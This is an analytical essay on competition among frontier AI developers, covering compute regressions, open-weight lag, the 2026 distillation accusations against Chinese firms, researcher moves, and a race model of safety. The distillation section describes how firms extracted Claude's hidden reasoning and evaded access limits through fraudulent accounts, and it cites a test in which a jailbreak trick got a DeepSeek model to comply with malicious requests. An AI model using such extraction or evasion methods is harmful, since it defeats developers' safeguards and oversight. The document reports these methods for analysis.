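Competition might eventually decline if only one or two companies can afford to train the best models. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Suppose that training a model costs $5 billion and answering everyone's questions for a year costs $1 billion. One company could serve the whole market for $6 billion, while two companies that each train a model and split the questions would spend a total of $11 billion.

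Narechania and Sitaraman add that users generate training data. More users would therefore lead to a better model, which would attract still more users, until nobody could catch the leader.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the second company doesn't have to spend $5 billion if it is willing to be six months late. Capability rises with training compute according to a power law, so each further gain requires a much larger increase in compute, and a company that spends far less is only somewhat behind. Better algorithms also keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level of capability. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4o at a fraction of the cost.

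They also think user data has lost much of its importance since reasoning models arrived, because progress now depends mainly on reinforcement learning in virtual environments, which engineers can build without many users. Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be useful, because the prospect of temporary profits encourages companies to innovate. They would leave the industry alone for now, since price controls could reduce quality and even raise prices in the long run.

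The argument about followers is convincing for older capabilities but weaker for the newest ones. A rival six months behind can match only the older models, which brought Anthropic less than a fifth of its revenue. Recent price cuts suggest that such rivals may still force down the price of newer models. The argument about data is also open to dispute. SpaceX is buying a coding platform, and Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would surpass every existing model after more training on SpaceX's own data. His prediction proves little about the value of that data, but SpaceX is acting as if the data matters.

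The strongest argument for concentration is now the amount of capital developers need. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending has been growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public offering and another $26 billion from companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. A newcomer without a product would struggle to raise similar amounts. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the first constraint on further growth in computing, but it based this on Anthropic, which already had willing investors.

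Both sides could therefore be partly right, with a handful of companies at the frontier and many others selling cheaper models a few months behind. Even Goldstein and Salib count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier. They sketch one future in which AI companies have enormous revenues but very thin profit margins. Such a company would struggle to pay for precautions that its rivals avoid, unless customers would pay more for a safer model.

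### Do buyers pay for safety?

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which fits his claim. But he was describing his own product, and the popularity of Claude Code could also explain that revenue.

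His argument is also more plausible for some kinds of safety than for others. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files or leak its customers' details. The bank gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops another user from designing a pathogen, and that safeguard may block some of the bank's own harmless requests.

There is also little sign that customers punish dangerous behaviour. Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, did not list lost trust after a safety incident among the causes of Anthropic's slow quarter. Anthropic did warn investors that managing safety risks poorly could damage its brand. It also warned that a serious incident at *any* frontier developer could harm the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, a careful developer pays for its own precautions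 but shares the benefit with its rivals, and it can still suffer from their mistakes.

Anthropic warned investors that its own technology was a possible existential risk, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's duty to balance profit against responsible development. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. But investors may not have expected Anthropic's caution to cost much. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus downplayed the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so the share price is weak evidence of how investors would react if Anthropic made such sacrifices.

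## Statistical studies of why rivals catch up

Goldstein and Salib's claim that a follower can catch up cheaply depends on where a model's capability comes from. If it comes mainly from training compute, any company that can pay for enough chips can compete, but if it comes mainly from methods that one developer keeps secret, that developer could stay ahead of richer rivals. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these influences in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

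### Compute, shared methods and secret ones

Mertens and colleagues compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They fitted a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to an outcome when the others stay the same:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and about 1.4 at 80%. Models are grouped into three release periods, and δ is the same for all models in a period, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer, so it captures the "secret sauce" of the title, which could be private training methods, better data, good engineering or a stronger model used as a teacher. The term ε covers everything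 else, including specialisation, experiments that happened to work and errors in the data.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing the other terms by β converts them into compute. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first period with the same compute, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to get the same score.

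By the same conversion, Microsoft and Nvidia used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the differences in scores, and the developer for 14%. Compute matters much more at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much training compute, which on its own would have added 2.9. Shared methods added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's, which subtracted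 1.3. For each model separately, compute explains 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues summarise these figures as 80–90%.

### Weak points in the data

The study leaves out reasoning models, which have held the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten, including OpenAI's o1, for lack of data on the computing power these models use while answering. With the ten included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, and GPT-4.5 already scored 85% on the test, which leaves little room to separate today's models.

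A more serious problem is that developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute. For the largest ones, the study relies on rough estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which imply about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimates for two later models are much lower, at 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels them speculative. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth of the estimate, compute would have added about 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, assuming the same β.

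Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and still found that scale mattered most. But the best late model in that version is DeepSeek V3, for which they calculated about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the same family, is 15 times lower, probably because the study's formula counts every parameter, while many recent models use only some of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time.

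With Epoch AI's lower figure, compute would have added about 0.6 to the log-odds between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3, slightly less than shared methods did. The published breakdown for this comparison is also inconsistent. Its parts sum to 1.2, but its stated total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply 1.8. The check therefore gives little support to the main result.

The result also depends on which models enter the regression. When Mertens and colleagues fitted it only to the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79, and shared progress was worth a factor of about 51 instead of 7.5. On those estimates, the growth in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or roughly two thirds, and shared methods for about 0.8. Sixty-one models are a small sample, so these estimates are no more definitive than the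 others, but the range suggests that it is safer to conclude that compute matters most at the frontier than to put its share at 80–90%.

The factor of 61 is even less relevant to the contest for first place. Microsoft and Nvidia owe it largely to small models, and a small model that learns from a larger one looks very efficient because the formula doesn't count the larger model's compute. The same regression estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are about 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, Google about 6 times and Meta about 5 times. The first three estimates are not statistically significant. If all five are accurate, the most efficient of these developers is less than three times as efficient as the least.

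### Who has the computing capacity

Those five developers also have similar computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The estimates are in millions of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or the equivalent in other chips.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
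|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The largest had less than three times the capacity of the smallest. In the regression, three times as much compute raises a score of 73% to about 80%. A 41-fold difference in efficiency between models from one company has a much larger effect, and it would still outweigh a threefold difference in compute if half of it (in log terms) were measurement error. A developer with somewhat fewer chips can therefore take the lead when one of its models turns out well and a rival's turns out badly. This fits the lead changes among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta and xAI have comparable capacity but never lead the ECI in the September table. Epoch AI's spring 2026 edition put xAI's Grok 4 less than 0.2 points above OpenAI's o3,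 so xAI may have led for about four weeks in the summer of 2025. Capacity therefore seems to be necessary for a long lead but not sufficient.

The same regression explains why companies with far less compute do not compete for the lead. OpenAI's capacity has grown about fourfold a year, and shared progress has been 7.5-fold over roughly 20 months, or about 3.5-fold a year. A follower that matches both rates increases its effective compute 14-fold a year. It will reach the leader's present level in about five months if it has a third as much compute as the leader, and in about 21 months if it has a hundredth as much. By then the leader will have improved just as much, so the follower will still be five or 21 months behind.

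Computing capacity can also move between rivals, because much of it is rented. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. A developer with money can apparently relieve a shortage by renting hardware, even from a competitor.

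### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models provide another measure of how fast followers catch up, because most of their developers have less compute. An open-weight model's lag on its release day is the time since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this with the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows between releases, an average of release-day lags is shorter than an average over the whole year.

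A lag in months is also different from a gap in points. In Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score about five months earlier, and the best closed model at the time was 6 points ahead. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to nearly 8 points, while the lag grew by only three days.

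The lag is much less certain than it looks. Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end would put it more than eight months behind, and the high end would put it ahead of every closed model then available.

Averages over many models are more reliable. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and about 7 points in October 2025, and at four months and 8 points for January to May 2026. It also reported that Chinese models, whether open or closed, were on average seven months behind American ones from 2023 onwards, with a range of four to 14 months. These averages mix developers with very different resources, so they don't show how quickly a company with OpenAI's budget could recover a lost lead.

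Cybersecurity tests give similar results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GLM-5.2, which China's Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

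It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's figures fell while Epoch AI's general average rose, and in October Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity for GLM-5.2's successor. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), written in June, extended a trend line on one index to project that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Its author warned that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture. On 3 December, Raschka's calculation still showed a lag of 93 days.

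A short lag can accompany a large gap in capability, because the lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the leader may have made a large jump since. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills resembled those of Opus 4.6. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected users two months before GLM-5.2 appeared.

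Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished test, in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 61%, and GLM-5.2 was well below even Opus 4.6. Developers can't train on problems they have never seen, so the unpublished test is probably the better guide. If so, the lag in general capability is longer than public benchmarks suggest. Using both kinds of test, CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's overall lag at about six months.

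### Why followers pay less

The training run that produces a finished model is a small part of its cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Both had to publish their spending before listing their shares in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
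|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent roughly $480 million on final training runs and $4.5 billion on experiments, artificial training data and models that never reached the public. A follower that already knew which designs worked could skip many of the failed experiments. It might learn this from publications, rumours, the behaviour of a rival's model or that model's outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps a company decide where to look.

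If followers save money in this way, final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but it falls to about 12% without the company's Hailuo video models. Z.ai's share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

The shares may also be a poor test of the idea. If a follower saves 90% on experiments and, being short of money, also spends 90% less on training its final model, its share will be the same as the leader's despite the large saving. A better test would compare the total amount, including experiments, that the first company and later ones spent to reach the same capability, but nobody outside the companies has the data for that.

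### How fast the cost of catching up falls

Researchers disagree widely about how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Their estimates of the yearly reduction include a factor of about 3, a factor of about 6, and a range of 16 to 60.

The data in the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues can produce figures of all three sizes. For the average model, shared progress of 7.5 times over about 20 months is 3.5 times a year. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, the compute needed by the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50, or about 6 times a year. Including small developers raises the reduction to a factor of nearly 8,000, or about 60 times a year.

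The higher figures compare the most efficient models from two dates, so they include private techniques and lucky results, and they grow when more developers enter the sample. They also leave out the resources used to train any larger model that served as a teacher. A low threshold matters too, because a small model with carefully chosen training data can easily score 15%, while the highest scores may still require a very large one.

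Comparing just two models can give absurd results. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 86 times fewer than Grok 4, yet it scored slightly higher on the ECI less than seven months later. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall more than 3,000-fold a year. A simpler explanation is that Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score, or that the estimate of its compute is wrong.

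How safe a lead looks depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth one uses. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute, and no prospect of getting more, would need about 25 months to reach the leader's present capability if efficiency improved threefold a year. It would need 15 months if efficiency improved 6-fold a year, 10 months at 16-fold and less than 7 months at 60-fold. The higher figures are better for estimating how soon someone can reproduce an existing capability with little compute. The lower ones are more realistic for a rival trying to set a new record, because it needs methods that work in very large training runs and can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

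### What would lengthen leads

A shortage of chips could keep followers further behind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity was growing fourfold a year, while the world's was growing threefold. If two companies started with 20% of the world's capacity and both grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's growth stayed the same, they would have about 80% within five years.

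The two leaders could then grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Without that investment, capability would probably improve more slowly and leads would last longer. But slower growth in compute would also make the discovery of new methods more important, and such discoveries are harder to predict than chip purchases.

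Chinese developers may already be short of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US government has tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. The tighter rules and stronger defences against distillation could increase the Chinese lag, now three to six months, to about nine months. This is a forecast, and DeepSeek is trying to avoid the restrictions by moving to Huawei's chips.

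Greater secrecy would slow the spread of new methods. In the main regression, there was no shared progress after the middle period, which ran from October 2023 to June 2024. Developers may have stopped sharing what they learned, but it is at least as likely that their best ideas went into reasoning models, which the study excludes. A new method may also stay exclusive only briefly, as happened with reasoning models. OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024 and kept the lead for 194 days, one of the longest periods in the ECI record. But in Raschka's comparison, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched the score of those first models only 130 days after their launch.

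If AI systems speed up their developer's own research, a better model helps to build the next one, which can widen a lead in capability without lengthening it in months. Suppose that A is two months ahead of B, that B is improving by 14 ECI points a year, and that each company's rate of improvement doubles with every 14 points it gains. A's lead grows from about 2.5 points to about 6.5 over the next ten months, but B still reaches each level exactly two months after A because it follows the same accelerating path.

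A's lead in months would grow only if B could not follow that path as fast. A might have more chips on which to run its AI researchers, or use its extra revenue to buy them before B could. It might also find methods that B's weaker models could not discover. But if A sold its best model to the public, B's engineers could use it too, and the lead might shrink. A developer that wanted to keep its lead would therefore have a reason to use its strongest model internally for longer before releasing it.

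## Documented routes by which capabilities spread

A developer's rivals can learn from its products, its former employees and its publications. Products are the best-documented route, because every request to a model leaves a record on its developer's servers.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants to improve its model, the student, by using a stronger one, the teacher. It collects a large number of prompts, such as descriptions of software bugs, sends them to the teacher, and discards the bad answers. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, as a model in pre-training predicts ordinary text. With enough examples, the student starts to solve new problems as the teacher would.

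In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the 2015 version, a student model learned to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible answer. An API doesn't provide enough information for that, so companies now train on the teacher's text alone.

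The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student might write eight summaries of a contract, and the teacher would score each one against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to write summaries like those that scored well. The student learns to meet the teacher's grading standards without copying its text.

The most valuable text is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, which most developers now hide or summarise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways to extract it. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between tags. Moonshot saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into the full text.

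### The accusations of 2026

In a February 2026 memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to hide this, according to Taipei Times (2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically and had disguised their requests by sending them through other companies.

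Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. In September it published much larger numbers and accused seven companies. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, assuming the three-month counts cover all 92 days.

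| Company | February report | September report | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

SenseTime, the seventh company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

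The MiniMax case shows how quickly a follower can react to a launch. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train, test and release its own model, so the whole process took much longer than a day.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government likely knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

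Moonshot declined to comment on the accusations, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times.

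The ministry is right that American companies also train models on competitors' output. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The American start-up Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so this did not require fake accounts. The ministry's reply doesn't address the allegations of fraud.

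### How much the copied answers explain

Lambert doubted in February that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and probably the work of a small team. He took the other two companies' use more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion.

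The September figures partly address his objection. DeepSeek's count of exchanges for two weeks in July was about 80 times its total in the February report. By Lambert's method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But many of the exchanges were not training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's. It saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but Anthropic does not say how many.

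Lambert also raises objections that don't depend on volume. Researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's answers made the student model worse, so a company needs skill to use them well. The best models also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. Using Claude as a judge avoids part of this problem, but the student still has to generate every attempt that Claude judges.

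The agencies' evidence has errors or at least needs explaining. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could have helped only with later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. These entries don't disprove the main accusation, but they make the lists unreliable for determining where a particular model got its abilities.

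Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the evidence. It supports US export controls on advanced chips, and it argued in February that observers wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work. If much of that progress came from Claude, the case for the controls is stronger. Anthropic would also gain commercially from restrictions on cheaper competitors. These interests don't make its counts false, but outsiders can't check them, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved. Just Security, which favours sanctions on the companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure that improvement.

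Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test of whether distillation is the core of Chinese development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim in October that the defences left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If distillation is the core, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027, unless their developers find another model to distil. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November, is too early to test this, because Moonshot probably collected most of its training data before the defences were in place.

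Distillation is a less likely explanation for the changes of lead among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, since a student model is usually, though not always, weaker than its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. He therefore thinks it unlikely, but possible, that a Chinese company could overtake the companies whose models it distills.

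### Researchers who change employers

Among the leading American developers, knowledge may spread more through people changing jobs than through copied answers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists several prominent moves in 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year and reportedly returned to OpenAI. Meta paid heavily for researchers, several of whom soon left.

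Researchers who move to a rival lab can't legally take code or a model's parameters with them, but they remember which ideas worked and which failed. If they know that an approach failed at large scale, they can save their new employer the cost of repeating it.

California law makes it easier for researchers to move between AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based there. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most non-compete clauses, so an employer generally can't stop a researcher from joining a competitor the next day. The employer can still sue over trade secrets. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

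These examples don't show how much a rival gains or how often researchers leave, because only famous departures make the news. Frequent departures also interrupt projects and unsettle teams, as Axios notes, so a company that hires constantly from its rivals may lose some of what it gains. A company's existing resources also help attract researchers, who told Axios that they care about computing power and influence over what a company builds. This favours the companies already in front.

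### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are the clearest example of a new method that spread. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first versions of o1 and said that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length. It did not publish the full training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, matching the first o1 models 130 days after their launch, and published its method. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question. Training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. No human has to write out a correct chain of reasoning, so the method mainly requires good problems and computing power.

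The 130 days do not reliably show how long it takes to reproduce a method. If DeepSeek had started its own work on reasoning before September 2024, the full effort took longer. If it learned from o1's answers, as OpenAI alleged, it would have needed more time without them. Yusuf Mahmood wrote in testimony to the House committee that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve R1. Even so, OpenAI's announcement alone helped every rival by showing the approach worked.

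After DeepSeek published its method and weights, other developers could study them without fake accounts, and DeepSeek could not tell who did. OpenAI and Anthropic could use the method as easily as anyone else, so a follower that publishes its work also helps the leaders.

Fear of copying has made some developers more secretive. Google at first showed users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, and outside researchers built on it. Google then hid it, probably to prevent distillation, according to Lambert. Hiding the reasoning may slow rivals, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check it for signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour.

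### Whether safety methods spread too

Some safety methods have spread by the same routes. In 2017, partly as a contribution to safety, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a model on people's choices between two examples of its behaviour, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two of the six authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic. Developers across the industry adopted the method mainly because it makes a chatbot more useful and pleasant to talk to.

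Developers also have a selfish reason to share defences against distillation. Anthropic passes technical signs of suspicious activity to other AI companies and cloud providers, and each of them protects its own lead by using them. But most of the benefit of a filter that stops users from designing a pathogen goes to other people. Publication spreads the knowledge of how to build such a filter but doesn't ensure that anyone pays to run it.

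Staff moves can spread safety knowledge too, but the people who have it may end up doing other work. Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, has reportedly returned to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

Distillation is the route least likely to pass on safeguards. Some safeguards, such as automated checks on users' questions and limits on who may use a model, are not part of the model, so training another model on its answers doesn't copy them. The answers can include refusals, but a company that wants examples of good programming has no use for those and will probably discard them.

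Anthropic claimed in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. It added that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biology or cyberattacks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. This is plausible, since general reasoning is useful across fields. But Anthropic's summary gives no scores and no comparison with a similar model trained on other data.

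Tests of Chinese models partly support the claim. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gave one of DeepSeek's models malicious requests combined with a common trick for getting around refusals. The model complied with most of them, while the American models in the comparison refused nearly all. Its safeguards were weak, but the results can't show that distillation was the cause, because DeepSeek may have done little safety training. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on a teacher's answers and one on other data, and compare how often each helps with harmful requests.

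Distillation doesn't have to produce an unsafe model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones for sale, and they can give the smaller models their own safety training and filters. A rival could do the same if it was willing to pay. But the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April memo that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately remove security measures, ASIS International reported.

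Safeguards can also protect a lead. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it sells only to selected customers. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to restrict their most dangerous capabilities. But the protection is limited. The US agencies say that Moonshot obtained significant data from Fable for Kimi K3, and Z.ai's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

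## Models in which firms choose safety once

When rivals can quickly copy a leading developer's advances, the developer gains less from being first, but it also has a smaller lead when it decides how careful to be. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can separate these effects. In the simplest models, each firm decides once how much safety to give up for speed and can't change that decision after seeing what its rivals do.

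### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents the best-known model of this kind. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. This is also the team with the highest sum of capability and risk, where risk is 1 − s. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

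Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, e can stand for the share of the prize that it misses by coming second.

Now let every team know the others' capabilities, and let the leader be ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth just under s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will therefore overtake the leader if

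s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader loses the race if its safety exceeds Δ/e, and it gains nothing by choosing less. It therefore chooses safety of Δ/e, or 1 if the gap Δ is at least e.

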